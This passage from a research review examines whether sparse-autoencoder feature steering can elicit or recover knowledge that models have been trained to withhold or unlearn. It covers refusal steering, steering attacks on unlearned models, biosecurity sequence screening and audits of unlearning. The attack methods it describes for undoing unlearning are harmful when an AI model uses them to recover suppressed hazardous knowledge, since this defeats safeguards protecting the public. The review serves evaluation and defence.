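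The correlation between crowding and the strength required reached −0.546 in Gemma 2 9B, but was no stronger than −0.266 in Llama 3.1 8B and disappeared at the deepest layer tested in Gemma 2 2B. Crowding separated easily steered features from difficult ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.82. AUROC is the chance that a random member of one group ranks above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Crowding helped to rank the features but hardly predicted the strength required, and in Qwen3-8B it predicted only whether a feature would respond at all. Anyone who wants to steer a model would still have to experiment, but could use crowding to choose better features to start with.

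At one layer of Gemma 2 2B, 88 of the 100 features raised refusals by at least 10 points at some strength when turned up, and in Llama all 300 did. Amplifying features that fire on dangerous requests may therefore make a chat model refuse more often. The evidence for this is weak, because Khan and colleagues did not compare these features with random directions, and steering strongly in almost any direction might have had the same effect. Their keyword-based classifier also caught only 57.5% of refusals.

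The team left for later a systematic test of the negative direction, which they described as the adversarially relevant one. While inspecting the outputs, they noticed that refusal rates fell substantially under strong negative steering. This fits the symmetry argument for refusal but does not show whether the replies that replaced the refusals were accurate. Khoriaty and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt that they were, since forcing down a refusal-labelled feature on biology text made their model fail at the questions.

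Turning a feature up or down can also have unwanted effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) covers 300 features in each of four models, from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1 8B. It measures whether a feature's effect stays the same across contexts and how much steering it changes other features. Steering was rarely clean, and the best predictor of a clean effect differed from model to model. A defender trying to spoil an answer can tolerate some side effects, but any of them could introduce an error into the technical answer an attacker wants.

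### Steering compared with asking

Even when steering brings up the right subject, asking for that subject in the prompt is much simpler. The benchmark AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) compares steering with prompts that tell the model to include a concept in its reply. Another language model gives each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, for fluency and for following the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that gets a zero on any of them gets a zero overall.

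Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part of the benchmark on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with features from two layers. They then repeated the calculation with only the features whose output score was at least 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE steering, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, new run, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
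| SAE steering, new run, filtered features | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filtered scores are about three times the original ones, but the filter accounts for only part of the gain. The new run scored higher even with every feature included, perhaps because it used a different sample of instructions. Compared with that unfiltered score, filtering improved the result by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

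Filtering also makes the comparison with the other methods uneven. Each AxBench concept comes with one feature, so removing the feature drops the concept from steering's average, while prompting and LoRA are still scored on every concept. The filter may remove the feature for the very subject a user wants. Even after filtering, steering scored only about half as high as prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen narrowed the gap by replacing the library's labels with tags that people had put on their posts in 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, including biology, chemistry, cooking and sports. For each feature in a Gemma Scope SAE, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens on which the feature fired predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches per forum.

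With these labels, steering Gemma 2 9B did about as well as AxBench's LoRA result on several forums. It also did clearly better than steering with 100 random features and their Neuronpedia labels. Removing the output-score filter made little difference, so the improvement seems to have come mostly from careful labelling. Some of the poor results with public libraries may therefore come from the labels, and anyone with a set of tagged posts can make better ones.

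Prompting still had the highest overall score. Steering had mostly caught up on the rating for including the concept, so much of the remaining gap must come from fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think this makes it less useful in production. The weakness also matters for elicitation, because a response that stays on the subject but doesn't answer a technical question is of little use.

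Steering can beat prompting on some tasks. Morise used steering to make models ask one of seven kinds of question about a debate topic, such as questions about causes or alternatives. When the target was questions about scope, steering Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope features from layer 31 produced them 92.5% of the time, compared with 25.5% for a prompt. Prompting did better for questions about criteria, at 97.5% to 80%. Steering beat prompting on five of the seven kinds when the better of two layers was used.

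This shows that SAE steering can control a model's output precisely. But Morise built each direction from at least 10,000 example questions and reported the best strength for each kind, which is very different from finding a feature by keyword. The task also concerned the form of a question and did not require the model to supply facts it would otherwise have got wrong.

### Talking more without knowing more

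All these tests measure the topic or form of the output, not whether a steered model gives more correct answers on the subject. A model can get full marks for including chemistry in its reply even if the chemistry is wrong.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) comes closer to the missing test. The model had to recognise hazards in a set of cases, and some of its internal features tracked those hazards. The intervention set those features to their average level in cases the model got right, or to twice that level. According to the full title, "mechanistic methods cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". Recognising a hazard is a different task from supplying dangerous knowledge, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a model will answer correctly once the relevant feature is high enough.

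There seems to be no direct evidence on whether amplifying features elicits hazardous knowledge. A search of arXiv turned up no paper that reports WMDP scores with features for the hazardous subject amplified. The published scores measure suppression. For example, Turani and colleagues rotated activations away from the cybersecurity topic but did not report rotating them towards it.

A fairly simple experiment could supply the missing measurement. Researchers could turn up a subject's features in an ordinary model, turn up random features by the same amount, and compare the test scores. The most likely result is little or no gain, because the question already activates the topic features and turning them up further adds no facts. That prediction rests on indirect evidence, however, and a model that knows an answer but rarely gives it might behave differently from one that never learned it.

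### Screening DNA and proteins

Some researchers have used features for a different defence, screening biological sequences with models that read or design DNA and proteins instead of text. A feature that fires on a risky sequence could be used to flag it, whether or not adjusting that feature changes what the model produces.

In a hackathon project, *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) tested this with Evo 2, an open DNA model with seven billion parameters. They looked for antibiotic resistance genes in DNA recovered from the chicken gut and human skin. For comparison, they matched each resistance gene with another gene of similar length and chemical composition, from the same genome wherever possible. They trained simple classifiers, or probes, directly on the model's activations.

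The basic probe reached an AUROC of 0.888 for resistance genes and 0.833 for genes that help bacteria cause disease. A version that learned which parts of a sequence to weigh more heavily reached 0.977 for resistance genes. Guntoro and colleagues also ran the activations through a public SAE with 32,768 features. Some features responded to resistance genes, but less consistently than the probes. The team found and displayed these features on the same data, so they present them as candidates and not as a tested detector.

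The probes scored only 0.599 at telling whether DNA generated by a related model, Evo 1.5, came from a prompt about antibiotic resistance. Some labels may be wrong, because the prompt does not guarantee what the generated DNA does. Still, a screen for artificial sequences would need better evidence than this.

Yu and Olson (2026), in *VFUSE*, trained SAEs on two open models: RFdiffusion3, which designs proteins, and RoseTTAFold3, which predicts how they fold. They used the activations to separate harmful proteins from harmless ones of similar length. They grouped proteins with similar sequences and kept each group entirely in either the training or the test data, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising a protein's family.

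At one layer of RFdiffusion3, a probe on SAE features reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.763 for a probe on the raw activations. Yu and Olson describe this as a significant improvement, but the gap of 0.054 is smaller than the variation between test runs, which was over 0.10 for both probes. The main dataset had only 275 samples, and SAE features gave little or no benefit on it at the other layers. On a larger set of toxins, they improved the folding model's probe by 0.041 at one layer and 0.017 at another.

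Unlike a raw probe, an SAE has features that can show which parts of a protein triggered an alert, which could help a human reviewer decide whether the alert is justified. For the yes-or-no decision, raw activations usually worked about as well as SAE features in both studies, and a specialised classifier for protein sequences has reached 0.92 on a different test set.

Yu and Olson also released their SAEs with a catalogue of features associated with harmful proteins. That amounts to a small public feature library for a model that can design proteins, so the symmetry argument applies to it as well. In preliminary experiments, however, they found that steering with these features had no effect on how harmful the designs looked to a separate classifier. The features could still help to detect harmful proteins.

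## Steering models back to facts they had stopped giving

Steering is most likely to produce a correct answer when the model used to give that answer and has since stopped. Four teams have tried to recover such answers, using trivia and other harmless facts. Three worked with deliberately unlearned models and did not use a feature library. The fourth used public SAEs, but on models that had lost facts as a side effect of further training.

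### Harry Potter, invented authors and single edited facts

In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned a chat version of Llama 2 to forget everything specific to Harry Potter. Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues tested whether steering could recover the forgotten information in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (2024). They compared the model's activations on a question with those on similar questions about unrelated people and places, and steered along the difference. This requires only the unlearned model and a question, so someone could try it without the original model or the answer.

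Seyitoğlu and colleagues prepared 62 short questions that the original model answered easily, and sampled many answers to each. They ranked the answers by how often their most common word appeared across the samples, then used AUROC to measure how well this ranking separated right answers from wrong ones. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Counting a success whenever the right answer appeared among the samples would have been too lenient, because a person who doesn't know the answer couldn't pick it out.

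Suppose someone asks a model that has unlearned baking which fat goes into croissant dough. Of ten answers, four are lard, three butter, two oil and one margarine. Butter is more common than oil and margarine, which make up three of the seven wrong answers, so the score is 3/7, or 0.43. If steering changes just one of the ten answers from lard to butter, butter leads lard by four to three and the score rises to 1. A user who picks the most common answer would then be right.

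On the Harry Potter questions, the original model scored 0.98, the unlearned model 0.75 and the steered model 0.92, so steering closed about three-quarters of the gap. The unlearned model was already leaking answers without steering, since it scored well above guessing. Steering made the right answer more frequent for many questions and slightly less frequent for a few. The team did not compare its direction with random ones, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from that particular direction and how much from simply disturbing the model.

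The same technique failed in two other tests. In one, the team took Phi-1.5, a much smaller model that had learned the TOFU facts about fictional authors, and made it unlearn two of them. On almost all of the 40 questions about those two, steering either didn't change how often the model gave the right answer or made it give the right answer less often.

The other test used ROME, an editing method that replaces a fact in a model with a false one, to change 20 facts in GPT-2 XL, such as a person's nationality or mother tongue. Steering made the false answers less likely, but it spread the probability over many alternatives without restoring the true answers. In the two examples the team shows, the true answer was among the likelier words, but a model could guess it from the person's name alone, as it could guess that someone with a Finnish name is Finnish.

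### Breadth as an explanation

Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the subjects differ in breadth. A model can link Harry Potter to his best friend through their school, adventures and conversations, which its training data covers in books, scripts, articles and blogs. Unlearning cuts many of these links, and steering towards the subject restores some of them. But the model may have learned an invented author's birthplace from a single sentence, so once unlearning cuts that link, no other link leads to the fact.

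The idea is plausible, but the tests differ in much more than breadth:

| Subject | Model | Where the model learned it | Method of removal | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Llama 2 chat | Original training | Fine-tuning on Harry Potter material | Score rose from 0.75 to 0.92 |
| Two invented authors | Phi-1.5 | Later fine-tuning | TOFU's unlearning code | No gain |
| Single facts | GPT-2 XL | Original training | Replacement with ROME | True answers did not return |

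Any of these differences could explain the results. For example, the edit in the ROME test may have overwritten the old fact, leaving nothing to recover no matter how many links the subject once had.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* that steering can recover isolated facts. They also used TOFU, with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. They taught the models about all 200 authors, then trained the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about two of them. A separate model judged whether each reply agreed with the true answer. Qwen's score on English questions about those two authors fell from 93 to about 3. Steering then recovered about half of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, far more than steering in random directions did. The pattern was the same for two other unlearning methods.

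Xiang and colleagues derived their direction from the effects of unlearning other authors, so it contained nothing about the two authors in the test. They used only English questions to derive it, yet it recovered some answers in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Both results suggest that unlearning had added a general tendency to withhold answers, and that steering weakened this tendency. The team's comparison of activations is consistent with this, since the unlearned model processed questions much as before in its early and middle layers and differed mainly in the later ones, where it prepares its output.

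The figures of 50% and 90% are upper bounds, because the team tuned the steering strength on the same questions whose answers it was trying to recover. The method also requires a copy of the model from before unlearning, and an attacker who had that copy could ask it for the facts directly. The experiment therefore shows that a model can retain a few dozen facts about two invented people after unlearning, but it is weaker evidence about what an attacker could do.

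The two teams also steered in different kinds of direction, Seyitoğlu and colleagues towards the subject and Xiang and colleagues against the suppression. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" about an author may still recognise the author's name, in which case steering it further towards the author would add little. This could explain why the results on TOFU differ, although the teams also used different models and unlearning methods. If this explanation is right, an attacker using a library whose labels name subjects would find the less useful kind of direction for recovering isolated facts.

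The unlearning method can matter even when the subject stays the same. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2024 steering test on Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare, with three models and five unlearning methods. Chance is again 0.5 on their score, but the original Llama models scored 0.5 or less. The score therefore does not measure how much a model knows and cannot be compared with the 0.92 above.

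All five methods met the team's standard for successful unlearning of Shakespeare in Llama 2. Steering then scored between 0.66 and 0.82 after four of them, including RMU, but 0.02 after gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the true answers less likely. Breadth cannot explain this difference because the subject and model were the same. The low score also does not show that gradient ascent deleted the knowledge. The team counted zero recurring words in the steered answers, so the model may have been writing nothing usable, as LLaDA did under strong suppression.

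Some of the high scores in this study come from models that had not properly unlearned the subject. The score for Harry Potter in Llama 3 was 0.945 after one method, but that model had failed the team's standard for unlearning. Peleg and colleagues did not test steering on any narrow subject, so a subject's breadth may still matter as well as the unlearning method.

They also looked for signs of recoverable knowledge in the activations. For each question, they took the difference between the activations on the original wording and on a version with the identifying names replaced, then measured how much these differences varied within a subject. In ten models, the differences pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter and in scattered directions for authors the models had never encountered. But scatter did not clearly predict which unlearned knowledge steering would recover. One measure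 of it correlated positively with recovery (0.48), while another, on a retrained set of models, correlated negatively (−0.45).

### Finding features by their trend

Models can also lose facts without anyone trying to remove them. When developers fine-tune a model on facts it did not know, it often gets worse at recalling facts it already knew. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) reproduced this damage in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, then used public SAEs to look for features that would reduce it.

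The team used short factual questions in 12 forms, such as where a person was born or what the capital of a region is. They first checked which questions each model could already answer. They then built seven equal-sized training sets in which unfamiliar facts made up 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and trained the model on each set for several lengths of time. This took at least 35 training runs per model. Accuracy on separate questions fell as the share of unfamiliar facts rose, and longer training made the drop larger.

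Dimakopoulos and colleagues ran the activations of every trained version through an SAE and recorded each feature's average activation. They kept only features whose activation rose or fell steadily as the share of unfamiliar facts increased. One of their two tests for a steady trend is Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of training sets, and *dⱼ* is the difference between the rank of set *j* by its share of unfamiliar facts and its rank by the feature's activation. A steady rise gives 1, a steady fall gives −1, and a value near 0 means there is no consistent trend. Two invented features show how this works:

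| Unfamiliar facts | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Feature B | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 3.5 |

The method keeps feature A and drops feature B. A's activation rises at every step and has a correlation of 1, while B's jumps up and down and has a correlation of 0.14. Comparing only the best and worst models would select B, because its activation changes by 2.5 between them, compared with 1.4 for A.

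The team repeated the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the questions and kept the features that passed and were among those that changed most in every resample. This left between 160 and 713 features for each model and direction of change, or at most 2.2% of the dictionary. The team then steered these features up and down in the most damaged version of each model and looked for the largest gains in accuracy on about 10,000 questions with known answers.

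### How much one feature brought back

The best features gave these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Trained on familiar facts | Trained on unfamiliar facts | Unfamiliar, best amplified feature | Unfamiliar, best suppressed feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3 | 17.8 | 21.7 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0 | 19.1 | 22.7 | 22.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9 | 15.7 | 20.6 | 21.9 |

Dimakopoulos and colleagues express the gains relative to the damaged model, so Llama's six-point rise from 17.8% to 23.8% is reported as 33.4%. The best single feature closed about two-fifths of the accuracy gap in Llama and Mistral and a fifth in Gemma. With steering, every model still answered more than three-quarters of the questions wrongly.

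All 12 leading features also raised accuracy in the fully trained models on a separate set of 10,481 questions, so the gains are unlikely to be an accident of choosing the best features on one set. The average relative gains on the separate set were 21.9% for Llama, 10.4% for Gemma and 31.3% for Mistral, compared with 20.7%, 14.5% and 33.8% on the questions used for selection.

The contribution of the search for steady trends is harder to judge. Steering with features that had no trend mostly lowered accuracy, but the team had not chosen them for their effect on accuracy. A better comparison is with features that changed a lot between the best and worst models but failed the trend test. Only 11% of these improved accuracy in Llama, 24% in Gemma and 33% in Mistral. In 11 of 12 comparisons at equal strength, the leading feature from the trend method beat the best of the rejected ones. However,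 the leading feature came from at least 160 candidates, while each rejected group had 40, so part of its lead may be due to the larger pool.

To test whether steering had recovered knowledge, the team took the questions that the damaged model got wrong and the steered model got right. The version trained only on familiar facts had also answered 72–87% of these correctly, depending on the feature. That is much higher than its overall accuracy of about a third, so steering mostly brought back answers that a less damaged version could give. The rest may be lucky guesses, or facts that the comparison version had also lost.

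Some of the overlap could also come from questions that are easy for both models. The largest gains were on questions about countries and capitals. For one Llama feature, questions about country of origin made up 57% of the gains that the comparison version also answered correctly. Such questions have few plausible answers, and some countries are correct much more often than others. Steering that makes a model more likely to name a common country would produce some right answers without recovering any particular fact, and the comparison version would often get the same questions right. Dimakopoulos and colleagues take their results as evidence that the facts were still in the model but hard to retrieve. That is the likelier explanation for most of the gains, but a test with less guessable answers would be more convincing.

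### What a feature library contributed

The team took its candidate directions from public SAEs, so it did not have to train its own. It found the useful features through dozens of controlled training runs and thousands of questions with known answers. It did not use the labels to select them, and looked at Neuronpedia afterwards.

For Llama, two of the leading features had geographical labels, one about locations and regions and the other about cities and countries. Amplifying the first raised accuracy, and so did suppressing the second. Someone searching for "country" might have found both features, but would not have known which to amplify and which to suppress.

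Dimakopoulos and colleagues conclude that suppressing features mostly recovers more than amplifying them. Their results are more mixed when one also considers whether training had made the feature stronger or weaker. The table gives the relative gain in percent for the best feature in each group, with the average of the ten best in brackets:

| Model | Strengthened, then amplified | Strengthened, then suppressed | Weakened, then amplified | Weakened, then suppressed |
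|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (3.8) | 20.6 (5.0) | 21.7 (13.9) | 33.4 (6.4) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.0 (6.9) | 18.5 (10.5) | 19.0 (11.0) | 11.5 (6.9) |
| Mistral 7B | 24.9 (11.9) | 39.2 (29.0) | 31.2 (22.3) | 39.8 (19.7) |

Among the best features, suppression did better than amplification in five of the six comparisons. On average, though, in all three models, suppression worked better for features that training had strengthened, and amplification worked better for features it had weakened. Amplifying a feature can therefore help a model recall facts, at least if something has already weakened that feature.

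The single best feature in both Llama and Mistral does not fit this pattern. Training had already weakened it, yet suppressing it further improved accuracy. The most effective pushes were also about two to four times as large as the overall shift that training had caused. Steering therefore did not return the model to its earlier state, and the team acknowledges that the results don't identify the cause of the forgetting. Someone without a measured trend and an answer key would struggle to predict which features help and in which direction to push them. This makes the symmetry between suppression and amplification harder to exploit, even when the knowledge is still in the model.

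The damage was also accidental, and nobody had checked that the facts stayed hidden. A developer who trains a model to unlearn hazardous knowledge can test it against steering before release and retrain it if the answers come back. Accidental damage may therefore be easier to reverse than careful unlearning, although Xiang and colleagues show that some deliberate unlearning is also easy to reverse.

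### From trivia to hazardous subjects

Hazardous knowledge includes both general material and specific details. Training data covers virology in textbooks, papers, encyclopaedias and news reports, so the general subject is at least as well connected as Harry Potter. If breadth makes knowledge easier to recover, steering could bring back much of the general material after weak unlearning. The details someone would need to cause harm may appear in only a few documents, which would make them more like an invented author's birthplace.

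Steering might restore a model's answers about general or widely taught material but not about rare details. Many WMDP questions cover the more general material, so a test like WMDP could overstate what an attacker gains. But Xiang and colleagues recovered rare facts once they had a direction that opposed the suppression, which is a reason not to assume that rare details will stay out of reach.

All these experiments asked for short answers, such as a name or a country, so Seyitoğlu and colleagues could pick out the right one by counting which word came up most often. This method works poorly on a long procedure because two samples will rarely agree from beginning to end. Long procedures also give a model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole procedure will be right only about 35% of the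 time. Someone attempting a dangerous procedure may have no safe or cheap way to check the result.

Models learn most of what they know about biology and computer security during their original training, but the TOFU facts came from a short round of fine-tuning. Xiang and colleagues warn that knowledge from the two stages may respond differently to unlearning. They also limit their conclusions to simple facts and small amounts of unlearning. Peleg and colleagues say that their measures still need testing on technical subjects.

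Even so, Arditi and Chughtai succeeded against RMU, a method designed for hazardous subjects, so such knowledge may still be recoverable from a model that has stopped giving it in ordinary use.

It is less certain whether a public library makes such recovery easier. The steering on the Harry Potter model did not use one, and the library-based method also required dozens of training runs on the unlearned model. Anyone able to do that many runs could instead train the model on ordinary text about the subject, which requires no search for features. In Suslik and colleagues' tests, such training undid most of the effect of CRISP and RMU on Llama.

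## Using features to test whether unlearning deleted anything

Further training can reveal that unlearning failed, but it also changes the model and may teach it the facts again. A developer who still has the original model can instead compare its activations with the unlearned model's. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with SAE features for 12 unlearning methods. It uses image classifiers, where each class is a clear target for forgetting and answers are easy to score.

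### Finding the features for a class

The classifier was a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. It had learned general image recognition from ImageNet-21K, a large photograph collection. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned it on two sets of ten classes, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, then made it forget birds from CIFAR-10 and petrol pumps from ImageNette.

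To find the features for birds, they ran pictures through an SAE and discarded features that always or never fired. They gave each remaining feature a precision *P*, the chance that a patch comes from a bird picture when the feature fires, and a recall *R*, the chance that the feature fires on a patch from a bird picture. They ranked the features by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A feature with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.72. A feature that fires on every animal has high recall but low precision, so it ranks lower. The team kept 20 features for birds and 40 for petrol pumps.

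They checked the selection by removing these features from the original model's activations at three of its later layers. Accuracy on birds fell by 95 to 99 percentage points and accuracy on petrol pumps by 83 to 99, while accuracy on the other classes rose by half a point or less. So the original model relied on these features for the chosen class and hardly at all for the others. The separation is much cleaner than in any of the experiments on biology features, probably because ten classes of photographs overlap less than school biology and virology.

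### Putting the original values back

The restoration test runs the same picture through the original and unlearned models. For each selected feature *j*, it replaces the unlearned model's value with

$$\hat{h}_j = h_j^{unl} + \alpha\,(h_j^{orig} - h_j^{unl})$$

The SAE then decodes the result, and the unlearned model's remaining layers predict a class from it. If the model recognises birds again, Jang and colleagues conclude that unlearning had suppressed its knowledge of birds without deleting it.

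With α = 1, the formula gives the feature its original value. Jang and colleagues used α = 10. If a bird feature has the value 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned model, the test sets it to 0.5 + 10 × 1.5 = 15.5, almost eight times the original value.

These are the percentage accuracies on the forgotten class for seven of the methods. Each layer column gives the accuracy after restoration at that layer.

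| Data | Method | After unlearning | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, birds | RandomLabel | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | AdvNegGrad | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | SalUn | 0.0 | 63.3 | 72.8 | 96.3 |
| | Retraining | 0.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| | Bad-T | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| | CF-K | 12.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 27.2 |
| | EU-K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNette, petrol pumps | RandomLabel | 0.0 | 4.3 | 82.8 | 99.8 |
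| | AdvNegGrad | 0.0 | 1.0 | 21.1 | 82.0 |
| | SalUn | 0.0 | 33.2 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| | Retraining | 0.0 | 43.4 | 84.8 | 99.0 |
| | Bad-T | 0.2 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| | CF-K | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| | EU-K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

RandomLabel, which trains the model to give wrong labels to pictures of the forgotten class, appeared completely successful only before the team restored the bird features. On both sets of pictures, the same eight of the 12 methods exceeded 80% after restoration in at least one layer. Only EU-K, which wipes some of the model's layers and retrains them, stayed at 0% everywhere. Jang and colleagues interpret this as effective deletion and recommend resetting or directly altering the layers that hold the features.

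### Why retraining failed the test

Retraining without the unwanted data is normally the standard that other unlearning methods try to match, but here the retrained model recovered the bird class almost completely. Jang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, because they had only fine-tuned the pretrained model again without the bird class, and it kept whatever it had learned about birds from ImageNet-21K.

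A language model retrained without one collection of virology papers could still have learned virology from other texts. This matters for hazardous knowledge, because a developer wants the ability gone regardless of which texts it came from. Learning from other sources may not matter when someone has asked a company to delete their photographs, because the retrained model never saw those photographs.

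Pretraining explains why the features exist, but not fully why the model chose the right label. CIFAR-10's ten output labels were new in fine-tuning, and the retrained model was given no examples of the label "bird", so it had no obvious way to learn that bird features belong with that label. The magnified features may have made the picture look unlike all nine familiar classes, so the model chose the tenth. If so, it gave the correct answer without ever having learned it.

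A retrained model is still a useful reference if one compares the features directly. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) defined features as the main patterns in a model's responses to a set of pictures, without using an SAE. They removed 20% of the training pictures from another image task and compared eight unlearning methods with retraining. Some unlearned models performed well on the standard measures but lacked features that retraining had produced. When they trained a new output layer to recognise flowers, the retrained model reached 90.3% accuracy, while the worst unlearned model, which lacked the most features, reached 75.5%.

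Dolgova and colleagues also prove, for a simple network, that deleting even a tiny part of the training data can cause a retrained model to learn a feature that the original model never had. Checking that the original model's features are no longer active therefore cannot show that an unlearned model matches a retrained one.

### A transplant can carry the answer

The restoration test copies feature values from a model that recognises birds, run on the same test picture. Choosing among ten classes requires little information, and the 20 copied features are those that best distinguish birds from everything else. The unlearned model may therefore only need to extract the answer from them.

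Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this concern in *TULIP*. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on all of TOFU's fictional authors and another without 5% of the data, so the second copy had never seen the missing facts. Given the question and the preceding tokens, it still predicted 61% of the tokens in the missing answers correctly, because grammar and context make many tokens predictable. When they replaced its activation at the current token with the one from the fully trained copy, its accuracy rose to 100%.

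The second copy had no hidden facts to recover, so the transplanted activation must have supplied them. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model computes its answer at some intermediate layer, and that the later layers mostly turn it into output. An auditor who treated this recovery as proof of suppression would fail even a model that had never learned the facts.

Jang and colleagues copy a few features instead of a whole activation, so the result doesn't apply directly to their experiment. But it offers another explanation for why restored accuracy on ImageNette rises from layer 8 to layer 10. They attribute the rise to where class information for complex images is most concentrated. If later activations are closer to the model's final answer, though, copying from them would also work better on a model that had lost the class.

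Some controls would help show whether the features recover knowledge the model still holds or supply the label themselves. Jang and colleagues could copy the feature values without magnifying them, activate random features equally strongly, or add the bird features while the model classifies pictures of aeroplanes. If the model then labelled the aeroplanes as birds, the features would be supplying the label. The most useful control would be a model trained from scratch without any birds, which the pretrained classifier cannot provide. Jang and colleagues report none of these controls, which matter because random features had a large effect in Seo and Kim's experiment.

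### What the zero for EU-K means

If copied features always forced the model to say "bird", EU-K should have recovered too. It scored 0%, which seems to answer the objection, but this depends on which layers the team reset. Standard EU-K resets only the last *K* layers and freezes the earlier ones, and the paper does not state *K*.

At a frozen layer, the original and unlearned models have the same activations, so the difference in the restoration formula is zero and multiplying it by ten has no effect. Even if the bird features were fully intact and only the new final layers were unable to use them, the test result would still be 0%. CF-K, which fine-tunes the last layers without resetting them, also leaves earlier layers unchanged in its standard form, and it too showed little recovery. The test may therefore miss the simplest kind of suppression, in which the features stay the same and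 only their connection to the output changes.

If the team also reset layers 8 to 10, the 0% may instead mean that the new layers represent pictures differently and can't use the original features. That would show that the test doesn't always supply the answer, but not that the earlier layers had lost the information. Bad-T is somewhat better evidence that a transplant can fail, because Bad-T normally trains the whole model and the transplant still recovered little. For EU-K, a developer could find out whether the earlier layers kept the information by training a new output layer on the frozen layers and checking whether it learns to recognize birds unusually fast.

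### How much an unlearned language model still encodes

Jang and colleagues suggest extending their method to language models. No one seems to have published a version that restores SAE features in an unlearned language model, but other researchers have compared language models' activations before and after unlearning.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, avoid a transplant by measuring what someone can read from the two models' activations. Let *Y* record whether a text belongs to the forget set, and let *B* and *U* be its activations in the original and unlearned models. The information that *B* gives about *Y* has two parts:

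$$I(Y;B) = I_{unique} + I_{shared}$$

The unique part is available only from the original model, so unlearning has removed it. The shared part is still available from both, and Goel and colleagues call it residual knowledge. To estimate it, they train two simple linear classifiers, one on each model's activations, and push them to give the same prediction for every text. If *H(Y)* is the uncertainty about *Y* beforehand and *L* is the average prediction loss of the two classifiers, then

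$$I_{shared} = H(Y) - L$$

For example, if half the texts belong to the forget set, *H(Y)* is 1 bit. If the classifiers' average loss is 0.59 bits, the residual is then 0.41 bits.

On TOFU, with Llama 8B, the results were:

| Method | Forget quality | Residual knowledge, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
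| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | 0.002 |

All five unlearning methods scored far above TOFU's pass mark of 0.05 for forget quality, but their residuals differed fivefold. The methods ranked in the same order in Gemma and Qwen. Retraining gave a near-zero result, which provides a control that Jang and colleagues lacked. This control works because the authors described in TOFU are fictional, so pretraining could not have taught the model about them.

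Goel and colleagues then checked whether the residual predicted how well two known attacks brought the knowledge back. One trained the model further on harmless text, and the other removed a direction from its activations. For comparison, they used a standard test of whether a model has seen a text in training. The correlations with attack success were:

| Model | Further training: residual | Further training: standard test | Removing a direction: residual | Removing a direction: standard test |
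|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Gemma | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Qwen | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The residual did better in all six comparisons. If these figures are treated as ordinary correlations, the residual accounts for 36 to 50% of the variation in success for further training and 20 to 31% for removing a direction. That is enough to flag a model as suspicious, but not enough to conclude that the knowledge is gone.

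The audit also doesn't establish that a model still knows particular facts, since a classifier can tell that a question concerns a forgotten author without recovering the author's birthplace. And because the classifiers are linear and the estimate is a lower bound, the audit can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

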